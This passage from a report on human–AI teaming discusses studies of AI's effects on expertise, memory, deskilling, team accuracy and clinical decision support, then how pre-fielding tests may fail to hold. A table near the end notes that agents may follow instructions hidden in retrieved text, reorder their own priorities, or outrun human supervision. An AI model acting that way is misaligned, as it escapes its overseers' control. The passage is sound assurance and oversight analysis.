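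*The Cybernetic Teammate*, which reports the experiment at Procter & Gamble, draws on earlier research to argue that, besides knowing who the expert is, a team must recognise where expertise is needed and bring it to the task. An AI agent can do some of this for people, but they then have to know what the agent knows. In *Unraveling Human–AI Teaming*, Lou, Lu and colleagues (2025) say a team needs to be aware of the agent's strengths and limits, and warn that an agent can give users false confidence by catering to their expectations. A cook who knows nothing about wine will usually send the waiter to the bar, but an agent may answer questions about wine and shellfish in the same assured tone, even if it has good information on only one of them.

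Suppose the owner copies the allergy notebook into the agent. All 17 staff can then look up an allergy, instead of only one, which helps when the waiter with the notebook is off sick. But one entry reads only "no nuts", and only the waiter who wrote it remembers whether the guest has an allergy or just dislikes nuts. If that waiter leaves, nobody on the staff will be able to check what the entry means.

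An agent can give more people more information while making that information harder to verify. People have access to information once it reaches them, but to verify it they need to know where it came from, have a second source that doesn't depend on the first, or have enough skill to judge it themselves, and an agent can weaken all three.

### Specialist knowledge for non-specialists

Participants in the Procter & Gamble experiment worked in either research and development (R&D) or commercial roles, and each two-person team had one person from each group. During a one-day online workshop, they developed ideas for their own business unit, such as new products or packaging. Those with AI used a tool built on OpenAI's GPT-4 models. Expert assessors scored the quality of each proposal and rated how technical it was, without knowing whether AI had been used.

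When people worked alone without AI, R&D staff tended to propose technical ideas and commercial staff market-focused ones. This gap largely disappeared among people who worked alone with AI. The assessors' quality scores did not depend significantly on how technical a proposal was, so the more balanced proposals don't seem to have been worse.

The quality scores below are relative to people working alone without AI, in standard deviations:

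| Arrangement | Difference in quality |
|---|---|
| Two people without AI | +0.24 |
| One person with AI | +0.37 |
| Two people with AI | +0.39 |

The first two figures each have a standard error of about 0.1, so the experiment is stronger evidence that one person with AI can match a pair than that they do better. Among staff who rarely developed products in their normal jobs, working alone with AI raised quality by 0.32, while working in a pair without AI raised it by only 0.02, though the latter estimate is very imprecise.

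It is less clear whether the participants learned anything about each other's fields. The researchers measured the proposals, not what people knew afterwards, and many participants kept more than 75% of the AI's sentences in what they submitted. A commercial specialist could therefore have handed in a sound technical proposal without being able to defend it to an engineer. The researchers ask whether AI really increases people's knowledge or only gives them temporary access to expertise.

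One result suggests that people who use AI may become worse at judging the work they produce with it. Every person or team came up with five ideas and then chose one to develop. Teams without AI picked their best idea about 50% of the time, compared with about 37% for teams with AI. Choosing at random would succeed 20% of the time. The range between the best and worst ideas was about the same in every group, so the choice doesn't seem to have been harder with AI. People with AI still ended up with better ideas because they had better ones to choose from. People with AI were also 9 percentage points less likely than people working alone without it to expect their proposal to rank in the top tenth.

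The researchers suggest that the AI may have praised whatever people showed it, or that people think less deeply about ideas they developed with its help. They did not test either explanation, and how well people chose was not one of the two main questions registered in advance. If the effect is real, a company could receive better proposals from staff who are less able to tell which proposals are good.

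AI may also make it harder to tell who knows what. A manager reading the proposals written without AI could often have guessed which came from R&D. If everyone's proposals look equally balanced, the manager may take a technical question to someone who can't answer it without the tool. The experiment offers little evidence on this, because most of the participants did not know each other and worked together for at most a day, so they had hardly any transactive memory to disturb.

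### What the next watch inherits

In the warship scenario by Richard and colleagues, the agent passes knowledge between people who do the same job at different times. An officer who comes on duty at 4 am inherits the agent's current picture of the surrounding ships and aircraft. The agent's memory spans several watches, so it may include patterns that no single watch would see, such as a ship that switches off its tracking signal at the same time three nights in a row.

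But the picture doesn't mark which entries are the agent's own inferences, so one wrong guess can lead to more. Suppose the radar picks up an unknown vessel at 1 am, moving at 12 knots. The agent infers that it is a fishing boat, because several others are working nearby, and records "fishing boat, 12 knots". The officer who takes over at 4 am can't tell from this entry that the speed was observed but the identity was guessed. At 5 am the vessel turns towards the warships. Because the agent has already recorded it as a fishing boat, it records the turn as a boat following fish. The new entry appears to support the old one, although both rest on the same guess.

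In a handover between people, the outgoing officer might have said, "We've put it down as a fishing boat, but nobody has actually seen it." The remark tells the next officer how far to trust the entry. But a tired officer might forget to mention the doubt, and an agent could record it every time if its designers made it do so.

Richard and colleagues describe the trade-off using two of their criteria for effective command. Shared awareness, which they define as consistency between watches, levels of command and partners, improves because everyone inherits the same picture. Calibrated trust, which means relying on the system only as much as its performance warrants, gets worse because the officer can't tell which parts of the picture are reliable.

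A rough calculation shows how much it can help to label the entries an agent has inferred. Suppose the picture contains 40 vessels. The sensors identified 30 of them with 98% accuracy, and the agent inferred the other 10 with 70% accuracy. On average, the picture then contains 3.6 errors, 3 of them among the inferences. If the inferences are labelled, an officer with time to check ten vessels can check those and cover an average of 3 errors. If they are unlabelled and the officer picks ten vessels at random, the checks cover an average of only 0.9. The picture is 91% accurate in both cases, so measuring its accuracy would not show that the labelled version is much easier to correct.

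One remedy is for the agent to label each item in its memory with its source. Richard and colleagues report that existing systems rarely record this. The agent has to write the label when it creates the item, because it is hard to tell later which unlabeled entries were guesses.

Labels would also help people correct mistakes. Suppose a lookout sees at 6 am that the fishing boat is a patrol boat. Someone would need to change the 1 am entry and also revisit the agent's explanation for the 5 am turn, which depended on it. According to research that Richard and colleagues review, an agent can hold both old and corrected memories without being able to tell which is authoritative, and corrections often fail to reach copies of the original memory or conclusions drawn from it. The agent would therefore need to label each inference as an inference and record what it was based on.

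### When two staff sections rely on one summary

An officer who can't trace where an entry came from can still ask someone else for a second opinion. This works only if the other person has different information or makes different mistakes.

Suppose the intelligence and operations sections of a headquarters each look for threats, and each independently misses 10% of them. Both sections then miss 1% of the threats (0.10 × 0.10). The headquarters introduces an agent that summarises the incoming reports, and both sections rely on the summary. If the summary omits 10% of the threats, both sections miss all of those, which is ten times the previous share. If each section also independently misses 10% of the threats in the summary, the share that both miss rises to 10.9% (0.10 + 0.90 × 0.01).

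The sections will also agree more often. In the table, they agree about a threat if both report it or both miss it. The last two rows are based on the simplifying assumption that the sections report everything in the summary and nothing else.

| Arrangement | Each section misses | Both miss | Sections agree |
|---|---|---|---|
| Independent sections | 10% | 1% | 82% |
| Sections with a shared blind spot | 10% | 5.3% | 91% |
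| One summary that omits 10% | 10% | 10% | 100% |
| One summary that omits 2% | 2% | 2% | 100% |

When the two sections work independently, exactly one of them reports a given threat 18% of the time. Each disagreement gives them a reason to talk, which may reveal what one of them missed. With a single summary, they never disagree, so nothing prompts that conversation. A commander who judged the staff by how often they agreed would see an improvement from 82% to 100%, even though the share of threats that nobody reported rose from 1% to 10%.

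Common definitions of shared awareness make it easy to confuse agreement with accuracy. Lou and colleagues take it to mean the extent to which team members have the same awareness of the things they all need to know. Two sections that have both overlooked a submarine meet that definition as well as two that have both seen it. Richard and colleagues avoid the problem by treating the accuracy of a commander's understanding as a separate criterion.

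The first row of the table understates how often human staff miss the same threats, because two sections in one headquarters probably read many of the same reports and had similar training. The second row assumes that 5% of threats are invisible to both sections, for example because no sensor covers part of the coast, and that each section independently misses enough of the rest to bring its total to 10%. Both sections then miss the same 5.3% of threats, and a summary that omits only 2% would be a clear improvement. The headquarters therefore can't tell whether a shared agent will help or harm unless it knows how often its sections were already missing the same threats.

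An organisation could give each section its own agent, but this helps only if the agents fail in different ways. Richard and colleagues warn that groups of agents built on one or two models can fail together for the same reason, and that testing one system at a time can't reveal this. They suggest buying from different suppliers. Even then, two agents that read the same incomplete database would leave out the same things, and agents that share a memory could all change their behaviour at once.

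Another option is for one section to read some of the original reports before it sees the summary. If it did this for a random fifth of the threats, and its staff were as accurate as before, the share that both sections missed would fall from 10% to 8.2%. The gain is small, but the section would also learn roughly how much the summary leaves out.

An organisation may be least able to check its information when the agent connects it to several other organisations. In Richard and colleagues' coalition scenario, the coordinating system makes the allies' pictures of the situation more consistent, but each nation finds it harder to verify the information in them. An officer who hears the same claim from three allies may count it as three confirmations, even though all three got it from the coordinating system.

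### Skills that fade

Someone with neither a label nor a second source can still check a claim with their own skill. For example, a doctor who is good at examining a bowel can find a growth without software, and can notice when the software has missed one. But such skills may fade once the software does part of the looking.

In *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues (2025) studied what people can still do without help after working with AI. A colonoscopy is a camera examination of the large bowel, done partly to find adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer. In late 2021, four Polish centres introduced software that marks possible growths on the screen. This software is much simpler than an AI agent, but it raises the same question.

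After the software arrived, the centres used it for some colonoscopies and not others, depending on randomly assigned examination dates. Budzyń and colleagues compared 795 colonoscopies from the three months before its introduction with 648 done without it in the three months after. Each of the 19 doctors had performed more than 2,000 colonoscopies. The share of examinations in which they found at least one adenoma fell from 28.4% to 22.4% (95% confidence interval for the fall, 1.6 to 10.5 percentage points).

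*Artificial Intelligence in Colonoscopy* (Zhou, 2025) reports smaller changes in other measures. The average number of adenomas per examination fell from 0.54 to 0.43, which could be chance. The number of advanced adenomas, the most likely to become cancer, hardly changed.

The study was observational, so something other than the software may have caused the fall. Zhou points out that the patients differed between the two periods, that it is unclear whether patients were chosen at random to be examined without AI, and that the researchers did not report how long the doctors spent looking. But one difference between the patients should have raised the detection rate rather than lowered it, because the share of women fell from 62% to 55% and the doctors were more likely to find adenomas in men.

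Venet Osmani, a professor of clinical AI, raised other objections in the Science Media Centre's *expert reaction to observational study looking at detection rate of precancerous growths*. The total number of colonoscopies, including those with AI, rose from 795 to 1,382, so the doctors may have been more tired or hurried. New technology also tends to bring other changes in how people work, which the study did not measure. Three months also seems a short time for someone with decades of experience to lose a skill, and the doctors may only have changed their habits. If any of these explanations is right, introducing the software may still have lowered unaided detection, but retraining the doctors might not restore it.

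According to The Hospitalist, Budzyń and colleagues were surprised that detection fell more at the centres with higher starting rates. The best doctors may have had the most skill to lose. Chance would also produce this pattern, because a centre with an unusually good three months will probably do less well in the next three.

A later trial in Norway did not find any loss of skill. Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026), in *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*, followed 13 doctors through 5,013 colonoscopies before they had similar software, while they used it, and after the researchers took it away. The table gives the share of examinations in which the doctors found a growth that they judged to be at least 5 mm across:

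| Doctors | Before | With AI | After removal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Less experienced | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |
| Experienced | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |

After adjustment for differences between patients, the only significant change was the rise among less experienced doctors while they had the software. Afterwards, they kept no significant part of that gain, but they did not fall below their starting level.

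The Polish and Norwegian results may both be right, because the Polish doctors were still using AI for other patients and the Norwegian doctors had stopped. Pedersen and colleagues suggest that the loss may disappear once the software is gone, which would fit Osmani's idea of a changed habit. An earlier study, which both sides of the debate cite, found that doctors' eyes travel less across the screen when the software is on. A doctor who gets used to waiting for its markers might also wait on days without it, but go back to searching properly once it is removed for good.

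Another possibility is that the experienced Norwegian doctors never relied on the software, since it did not help them find more growths, and so had little to lose. The trial also can't rule out a modest loss. For the experienced doctors, the odds of finding a growth after the software was removed were between 24% lower and 12% higher than before. In Poland, the odds fell by an estimated 31%, with a confidence interval of 11% to 47%. The less experienced doctors had over a year to improve through ordinary practice, which could have hidden a loss.

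The same problem affects a three-year study by Okumura and colleagues, which found that unaided detection did not decline after the software arrived. The editorial *Long-term learning and not deskilling* calls this result a reassuring signal. Pedersen and colleagues are more cautious, because doctors may improve over three years with or without AI.

Scientific American reports a survey in which 77% of US physicians and 70% of nurses feared losing skills through over-reliance on AI. But *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI's effects on clinical reasoning, found direct evidence of such a loss in only one study, the Polish study. The Polish researchers say in a reply to critics that they meant it to generate hypotheses rather than settle the matter. Together, the studies make a temporary fall in unaided performance plausible but provide little support for a lasting loss of skill.

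Even a temporary fall in doctors' unaided detection could make AI look more effective in trials than it is. Zhou cites a review of 44 randomised trials in which doctors found adenomas in 44.7% of colonoscopies with AI and 36.7% without it. If the doctors in the comparison groups also used AI on other days, and their unaided detection fell by 6 points as in Poland, that fall would account for three-quarters of the 8-point difference. Budzyń and colleagues raise this possibility, but Zhou notes that it is hard to support without checking how each trial assigned its doctors.

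Losing a skill is not always harmful. In a letter about the Polish study, published under the same title, van de Sande, Sleijfer and colleagues (2025) argue that when a tool reliably takes over part of a task, people practise that part less and can give more attention to the rest. A doctor who spends less effort scanning for growths might take more care to see every fold of the bowel. They consider the loss of skill unsafe only if the hospital fails to preserve the skills it will need when the software is missing or wrong.

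A hospital may not notice that its doctors have become worse at finding adenomas without AI. Colleagues will still assume that an experienced doctor can find them unaided, as they could before the software arrived, and good results with AI will seem to confirm this. Van de Sande and colleagues therefore recommend that hospitals record detection rates with and without AI separately, and schedule regular practice with the software switched off. If the software does help, patients examined during that practice would lose the benefit. Practising on simulated cases, which they also suggest in their letter, would avoid this but would not show how well doctors detect adenomas in real patients.

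## How the same agent raises or lowers team performance

An agent that gives good recommendations can still leave an organisation worse off, depending on what people do with them. A simple formula separates the two ways in which people affect the result. It applies to decisions with two options, where rejecting a wrong recommendation always produces the right answer:

Team accuracy = a(1 − f) + (1 − a)c

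Here a is the agent's accuracy, f is the share of its correct recommendations that people overturn, and c is the share of its wrong ones that they correct.

Suppose the restaurant's agent recommends whether to accept each delivery or send it back, and a member of staff makes the final decision. The agent is right about 90% of deliveries. The table shows how accurate the decisions are if staff respond in three different ways:

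| How staff respond | f | c | Team accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Careful: they rarely overturn correct recommendations and catch most wrong ones | 0.02 | 0.60 | 0.942 |
| Passive: they approve almost everything | 0.02 | 0.10 | 0.892 |
| Overactive: they catch most wrong ones but overturn many correct ones | 0.10 | 0.60 | 0.870 |

The agent alone would score 0.900. Careful staff raise that score by 4.2 percentage points. Overactive staff lower it by 3 points, although they catch just as many of the agent's mistakes.

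An accurate agent gives reviewers few wrong recommendations to correct and many correct ones that they might overturn. To improve on an agent with accuracy a, the share of its wrong recommendations that they correct (c) must be more than a ÷ (1 − a) times the share of its correct recommendations that they overturn (f). That is 9 times for an agent that is 90% accurate and 99 times for one that is 99% accurate. Reviewers who improve on one agent's results can therefore worsen those of a more accurate agent, unless they also learn to overturn fewer correct recommendations.

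A cook who ignores the agent and is right 80% of the time has an f of 0.20 and a c of 0.80, so the formula gives 0.80 however good the agent is. The overactive staff's 0.870 is better than this cook would do alone, but worse than letting the agent decide.

### How the arrangement changes the two shares

Decision rights determine who may overrule the agent and how easily. Suppose the owner requires a second person to agree before anyone overrules it. Among the overactive staff, this rule might lower f from 0.10 to 0.05 and c from 0.60 to 0.50, which would raise accuracy from 0.870 to 0.905. Among the careful staff, it might lower f from 0.02 to 0.01 and c from 0.60 to 0.50, leaving accuracy almost unchanged at 0.941. The passive staff already correct too few errors, and the rule would probably make them correct even fewer.

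Conversation can improve both shares. A driver might mention that the van's refrigeration failed for an hour, so the cook sends back fish that the agent recommended accepting. A colleague might explain that a supplier has recalled a batch of oysters that look good, so the cook follows the agent's recommendation to reject them, which had seemed wrong. If drivers start reporting to the agent and leaving the boxes at the door, the cook will hear less about failed refrigeration, and c will probably fall.

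People also need information that is right where the agent is wrong. The smell of the fish can help if the agent judges from photographs and temperature readings. But extra information can do harm. A week-old list of recalled batches could lead staff to overturn correct recommendations.

If staff have time to check only a third of deliveries and approve the rest, the shares f and c both fall to a third of their former values. The careful staff's accuracy drops from 0.942 to 0.914, while the overactive staff's rises from 0.870 to 0.890.

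The National Academies' *Human-AI Teaming Methods and Models* reaches a compatible conclusion, based on its committee's judgement. It argues that people and AI together will not outperform either alone unless people can predict what the AI system will do, trust it appropriately, make accurate decisions from its output, and control it in time.

The formula leaves out time and money. If each check takes 5 minutes, the careful staff spend 83 hours on 1,000 deliveries to get 42 more of them right, or about two hours per extra correct decision. The formula also counts every error equally, although accepting one box of bad mussels may do more harm than sending back twenty good ones. Finally, it treats decisions as separate, so it misses conflicts between them, such as when a cook sends back the fish and a colleague puts fish on tonight's menu, each for good reasons.

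### Why people and AI often do worse than the better of the two

Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2024), in *When combinations of humans and AI are useful*, combined the results of over 100 experiments. On average, people working with AI did significantly worse than the better of the two alone. But they usually did better than people alone, and Ju and Aral (2026), in *Collaborating with AI Agents*, put the share of studies where this happened at 85%. Both findings can be true because a person working with an agent can do better than the person alone and still do worse than the agent alone. For example, a cook who is right 80% of the time alone might be right 87% of the time with an agent that is right 90% of the time.

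Human-AI combinations tended to gain when people were better at the task than the AI, and to lose when the AI was better. One possible reason, based on the formula, is that a more accurate AI leaves people fewer mistakes to correct. MIT Sloan (2024) reports that combinations often fell short on decisions but showed promise on creative work, perhaps because people can keep the best parts of a draft instead of accepting or rejecting all of it.

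AI has improved a great deal since these experiments, so their average is a poor guide to what today's agents add. In *Fostering human learning is crucial for boosting human–AI synergy*, Berger, Burton and colleagues (2025) re-analysed the same experiments, from 74 studies, and questioned whether participants had a fair chance to learn when to trust the AI. Participants typically had one session of about 30 cases with no practice, and nobody told them afterwards which answers were right. Only 10 studies included any conditions with such feedback.

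The table compares the combination with the better of the two alone, in standard deviations:

| Experiments | Without feedback | With feedback |
|---|---|---|
| All | −0.17 | +0.12 |
| Those where the AI explained its output | −0.31 | +0.30 |

Only the −0.31 is clearly different from zero. The +0.30 comes from just 24 results, and no study varied feedback alone. The pattern is still plausible, because people who never learn whether an explanation led to the right answer may come to trust any explanation that sounds good.

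If feedback helps, an organisation could improve its results without changing the agent, by telling people how their decisions turned out. But everyday feedback is often one-sided. Restaurant staff soon find out when they have accepted bad fish, but never when they have sent back good fish. They may learn to catch more of the agent's mistakes without noticing how many of its correct recommendations they overturn.

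### A better player on a worse team

The formula's assumption that decisions are separate fails badly in a task that depends on coordination. In *Super Mario Meets AI* (Dell'Acqua, Kogut and Perkowski, 2025), 110 pairs of people played a video game, gathering ingredients in one-minute rounds. Two pairs shared a screen and had to avoid crashing into one another. After six rounds, the game's automated player replaced one person in some of the pairs.

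Alone, the automated player collected an average of 7.5 ingredients per round, compared with 6.4 for people, and only 3% of people beat it, Kogut said in Harvard Business Review's *When AI Teammates Come on Board* (2024). Yet when it replaced one person in a pair, the pair collected 8% less than unchanged pairs in the first round after the swap. Adding up the individual averages would have given a gain of about 9%, from 12.8 ingredients to 13.9. The shortfall halved over the next four rounds and disappeared in the last.

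People with an automated partner collided more often, trusted their team less and made less effort. 84% preferred a human partner, even though the whole team shared any bonus. Performance fell most among weaker players, while pairs with a highly skilled human player collected slightly more than before. Columbia Business School's *Understanding How AI Affects Team Performance* suggests that skilled teams had routines that made it easier to integrate the new partner.

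Some of the loss may have come from losing a familiar partner, since the unchanged pairs kept theirs. Kogut responds that the all-human pairs sharing a screen with an automated player also did worse at first, and that this happened only with automation. But those pairs also had to get used to a new player's movements, so their initial decline does not rule out unfamiliarity as the cause.

The recovery is better evidence about organisation than the initial loss is. The automated player came with the game and presumably did not learn, so the gap probably closed because people adapted to it. Even then, pairs in which a much stronger player had replaced an average one did no better than unchanged pairs.

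*Evaluating human performance in competitive and collaborative human-machine teams* (Medical Xpress, 2023) describes a similar experiment with a game like Pong. All-human teams did better even when the researchers matched the automated player's skill to that of the human players, so the difference does not seem to come from individual skill. The researchers attribute it to people's better sense of how to adjust to a partner.

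It's unclear whether teams would adapt as well over months or years. *AI: Not Always a Team Player*, from the McCombs School of Business, describes a simulation of software teams in which AI raised productivity to 12.5 times its starting level, but productivity began to fall after six months. Three years later it was three times the starting level. The simulated workers became so specialised that they stopped understanding one another's work. These numbers depend on assumptions about how fast people learn and forget, so the simulation illustrates how a gain could fade without measuring how often that happens.

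### Making advertisements with an agent

Ju and Aral tested a more typical office task. They randomly assigned 2,234 people to work with either another person or an AI agent running on GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024. The agent could chat, edit text, and choose or generate images. Each team had 40 minutes to make as many advertisements as possible for a think tank's annual report, and the teams made 11,024 in total.

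People working with the agent produced 50% more advertisements per worker than people in human pairs, but a pair still made about a third more in total than one person with the agent. On a seven-point scale, other people rated the advertisements made with the agent 0.33 points higher for text and 0.13 points lower for images. They said they were about equally likely to click on either kind. The advertisements made with the agent were also more alike.

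The experiment can't show how much the agent contributed because, unlike the one at Procter & Gamble, it had nobody working alone for comparison. Decision rights also differed. Both members of a human pair had to confirm each advertisement before submitting it, but a person working with the agent decided alone, since the agent could not submit anything. Some of the 50% may come from not needing a second person's approval.

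People paired with the agent sent 62% more messages than people with a human partner, and a larger share of their messages concerned the task. The share of social and emotional messages was 18% lower, but their number probably rose by about a third because people sent more messages overall. People paired with the agent also made 62% fewer edits to the text themselves and left 58% of the text work to the agent, while human pairs split the work evenly.

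Ju and Aral argue that task-focused communication improves results with an AI partner but not with a human one. Their figures support this for the ratings of text. For the number of advertisements, task-focused messages had almost no relationship with output among people working with the agent. The large positive figure they report is the difference between that relationship and the one in human pairs, where more task-focused messages went with much lower output. Participants also chose how to communicate, so those who gave the agent clear instructions may simply have been better at making advertisements.

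Ju and Aral then ran a sample of about 2,000 advertisements on the social network X, where users saw them 4.9 million times. Advertisements from the two kinds of team did about equally well. Those with better text tended to get more clicks, and those with better images tended to cost less per click, so Ju and Aral conclude that the agent's strength in text and weakness in images cancelled out. But they estimate that the better text would raise the share of views that led to a click only from about 0.153% to 0.155%, and that the worse images would add about 4 cents to the cost of each click. The field test was much too small to detect either difference, so it can't show that they cancelled out.

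One comparison by Ju and Aral comes closer to keeping the technology the same. They did not tell participants whether their partner was a person or an AI. Among participants paired with the agent, those who recognised it as an AI sent more messages and delegated more. Their belief may have changed how they worked, as it seems to have done in the earlier experiments with supposedly synthetic pilots. But only about 70 of the 1,258 people paired with the agent thought their partner was human, and anyone undecided counted as having recognised the AI.

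### Introducing a tool to clinicians

Penda Health, which runs primary care clinics in and around Nairobi, introduced the same basic tool, AI Consult, in two stages. *AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care* (Korom, Kiptinness and colleagues, 2025) describes how the tool uses GPT-4o to check a clinician's notes during a visit. It shows green for no concern, yellow for advice, and red for a warning that the clinician must acknowledge but may ignore. AI Consult only advises, so it is not an agent in the full sense, but its value depends on many of the same things as an agent's.

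Penda gave the tool to a randomly chosen half of the clinicians at 15 clinics. In the first month, February 2025, these clinicians received initial training but no organised encouragement to use it. From March to mid-April, colleagues coached them, managers tracked how often they left red warnings unresolved, and each clinician learned how they compared with their peers. Coaches also asked clinicians to write their notes during the visit. Some had been writing them afterwards, when a patient might already have collected the wrong medicine.

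Independent doctors rated the notes from a sample of visits without knowing which clinicians had the tool. The table shows how much lower the error rate was among clinicians who had it:

| Type of error | February | March–April |
|---|---|---|
| Taking the patient's history | 16.7% | 31.8% |
| Choosing tests | 13.8% | 10.3% |
| Diagnosis | 6.4% | 16.0% |
| Treatment | 4.3% | 12.7% |

The February results for diagnosis and treatment could be due to chance, while those for March and April are statistically significant. This difference doesn't establish that the tool's effect grew. A rough calculation from the published confidence intervals suggests that chance alone would produce as large a change about 7 times in 100 for treatment and about 18 times in 100 for diagnosis.

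The change in how clinicians responded to warnings is clearer. The tool also ran silently for clinicians without access to it, so Korom and colleagues could count the warnings those clinicians would have received. At first, 35–40% of visits in both groups ended with an unresolved red warning, so the tool had made almost no difference by this measure. The rate later fell to 20% among clinicians with the tool and stayed at 40% among the others.

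The improvement can't all be attributed to coaching, because Penda also improved the software in February. It rewrote the model's instructions, adjusted the thresholds for warnings and fixed delays. Early on, red warnings did not appear reliably. One infant with low oxygen levels died after a visit in which the tool had recommended giving oxygen, and it is unclear whether the clinician saw the warning. Clinicians also had more practice by March. But the gap between the two groups kept widening during March and April, when most of the software changes were apparently complete, which makes it more likely that coaching or practice contributed.

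The ratings may also exaggerate the improvement in care, because the doctors who rated the care saw only written notes. Clinicians with the tool wrote longer notes, so some of the apparent reduction in errors may reflect better record-keeping. Their visits took longer, at a median of 16.4 minutes, compared with 13.0 for clinicians without it. OpenAI funded the study, and several of its employees helped write it.

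The Penda Health study supports the claim that a capable model can have little effect until clinicians see its warnings in time and act on them. OpenAI goes further in *Pioneering an AI clinical copilot with Penda Health* (2025), arguing that model performance is no longer the limiting factor. The study did not test this, because Penda did not try a better or worse model with the same coaching.

### A trial without added incentives

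Four days after the coached rollout ended, a separate trial of an almost identical tool began in Penda's clinics. *Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care* (Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues, 2026) reports the trial, which randomly assigned 103 clinicians to work with or without the tool and analysed the results for 9,347 patients. Although the trial added no incentives to use the tool, an expert panel judged that clinicians with it were more likely to record an appropriate diagnosis and treatment plan.

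The tool can therefore improve notes and plans without continued coaching. But many clinicians had presumably used it with coaching only days earlier, and some in the comparison group may have kept habits they learned from it. The two studies used different raters and measures, so it is impossible to tell whether the benefit shrank when the coaching stopped.

Patients did not clearly benefit. Treatment failure, which included unresolved symptoms, emergency care and missed diagnoses, occurred in 2.2% of patients whose clinicians had the tool and 2.0% of the others. After adjustment for differences between clinicians and clinics, the odds of failure were 23% lower with the tool, but the confidence interval ran from 45% lower to 8% higher. WEMU's *This AI tool promises a 'second sight of eyes' to clinicians* (2026) reports a 23% decrease in treatment failures, but that figure applies only to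 the adjusted odds. Bilal Mateen, one of the researchers, told the station that a trial would need about 139,000 people to detect a meaningful difference.

Clinicians in the trial also disregarded some sound advice. The expert panel reviewed 1,000 red warnings and judged the advice mostly or definitely sound in 918 cases. Clinicians followed the advice fully in 195 cases, partly in 573 and not at all in 232. Even if those 232 included all 82 cases where the advice was not clearly sound, clinicians disregarded sound advice in at least 150 of the 918 cases, so f in the formula was at least 0.16.

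In the panel's judgment of these cases, clinicians would therefore have done better overall by following every warning than by choosing which to disregard. There is still a case for letting them choose, because a few of the 82 warnings could have led to serious harm. Clinicians may also have known things that the notes did not record. In the earlier study, they complained that the tool recommended drugs they could not get and warned against injections even when a patient was vomiting too much to keep tablets down.

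### Separating the arrangement from the agent

To isolate the effect of an arrangement, researchers need to use the same AI in every group and let chance decide which group gets which arrangement. None of these studies did both when comparing different ways of working with an AI:

| Comparison | Same AI? | Arrangement assigned by chance? |
|---|---|---|
| Penda before and during coaching | Same model, changed software | No |
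| Super Mario pairs in early and late rounds | Apparently | No |
| Super Mario pairs with weaker and stronger players | Yes | No |
| Ju and Aral's participants who did or did not recognise the agent | Yes | No |
| Earlier experiments with and without feedback | No | No |

Studies by Ju and Aral and by Dell'Acqua and colleagues randomly assigned people to human or automated partners. They show the effect of replacing a person with an AI, which changes both the partner's abilities and the way the team works. The A2C2 experiments compared team structures more directly but used no AI agents.

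In these studies, people improved results when they knew something the AI did not, or when they could combine its work with their own. At Penda, the tool's warnings were more useful when they arrived before the patient left and when clinicians had a reason to respond. Results were worse when people overruled an AI that was better at the task than they were, or had to coordinate from moment to moment with a partner whose movements they could not predict.

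Penda's two stages give the best indication of how much the arrangement might matter. The reduction in treatment errors was 8.4 percentage points larger in the coached period than in February. If coaching and new working habits accounted for only half of that difference, they would have reduced errors by about as much as the tool did in its first month.

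## Why test results from before fielding may not hold afterwards

A test of Penda's tool would have shown little benefit if it had ended in February, and much more if it had begun in March. Most organisations have only one set of results when they decide whether to field an agent, and they have to judge whether those results will still apply in everyday use.

Engineers set out that judgement in an assurance case, which consists of claims about a system, the evidence for them, and an argument that connects the two. Suppose the restaurant's owner tries out the delivery agent for a month before buying it:

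- Claim: staff using the agent will judge at least 93% of deliveries correctly.
- Evidence: during the trial, they judged 942 out of 1,000 correctly.
- Argument: next year's deliveries, staff and working habits will be similar enough for the figure to carry over.

Sound test evidence can still fail to support a claim about the fielded system. Richard and colleagues consider the argument from evidence to claim the weak point for AI agents. Testers examine a particular system, under particular conditions, at particular points, using particular measures, and their evidence supports the claim only as far as each of these matches real use. An organisation can complete every test its procedures require without checking that match.

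### The error of a test

Performance depends on both the technology and the organisation, so it can be written as Y(technology, organisation). If the agent stays the same, then:

Error of the test = Y(agent, fielded organisation) − Y(agent, tested organisation)

Suppose the restaurant's staff are careful during the trial, when they know the owner is watching, and become passive a few months later. From the earlier calculation, their accuracy is 0.942 in the trial and 0.892 afterwards, so the error is −0.050. Suppose also that staff without the agent judge 0.900 of deliveries correctly:

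| Arrangement | Accuracy | Change from working without the agent |
|---|---|---|
| Staff without the agent | 0.900 | – |
| Staff with the agent, during the trial | 0.942 | +4.2 points |
| Staff with the agent, after fielding | 0.892 | −0.8 points |

The owner expected 420 fewer mistakes in every 10,000 deliveries and instead gets 80 more.

A bigger trial would not have helped, because it would only have estimated more precisely how careful staff perform, and the owner needs to know how passive staff perform. With 1,000 deliveries, the 95% confidence interval for the trial result runs from about 0.928 to 0.956. With 10,000, it narrows to between 0.937 and 0.947.

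The gain can disappear even if staff catch some of the agent's mistakes. If they still overturn 2% of its correct recommendations, accuracy falls back to 0.900 once they catch only 18% of its mistakes instead of 60%.

Tests run before fielding can also underestimate later performance. In the Super Mario experiment, pairs did worse just after an automated player joined them but recovered within six rounds, so a one-round test would have missed the recovery.

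### Eight assumptions behind the argument

From descriptions of established test methods, Richard and colleagues drew out eight assumptions that testers make about whatever they are testing. They argue that agents weaken all eight:

| Assumption | How it can fail |
|---|---|
| Testers can divide behaviour into classes and sample each one | Two actions of the same type can have very different consequences |
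| Testers know what inputs the system will receive | The agent picks its own sources, and text it retrieves may contain instructions that it follows |
| The connected tools and systems are fixed before fielding | Other agents or tools join later |
| Repeated trials are independent draws from a stable process | A small early variation affects every later step |
| Evidence stays current until someone declares a change | Memory and working habits change without any declaration |
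| The objective stays fixed | The agent reorders its priorities |
| Tested parts predict the assembled whole | Agents exchange text that nobody specified in advance |
| A person can supervise the system | The person lacks the time or understanding to step in |

Richard and colleagues inferred this too, without running experiments. They acknowledge that classified programmes, or test teams working informally, may already deal with some of the gaps. Three of the assumptions matter most when the organisation changes and the technology doesn't.

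Testers usually keep evidence current by freezing the model, recording its version and testing again after a defined change. This works if the record includes everything that affects performance, but it often leaves out the agent's memory, as in the warship scenario, and its users' habits. In the restaurant, the version number stays the same from the last day of the trial to the day the staff stop looking in the boxes. Richard and colleagues add that regression testing, which checks whether a new release has broken anything, starts from a declared release. It provides no method for setting a new baseline when behaviour has changed without a release.

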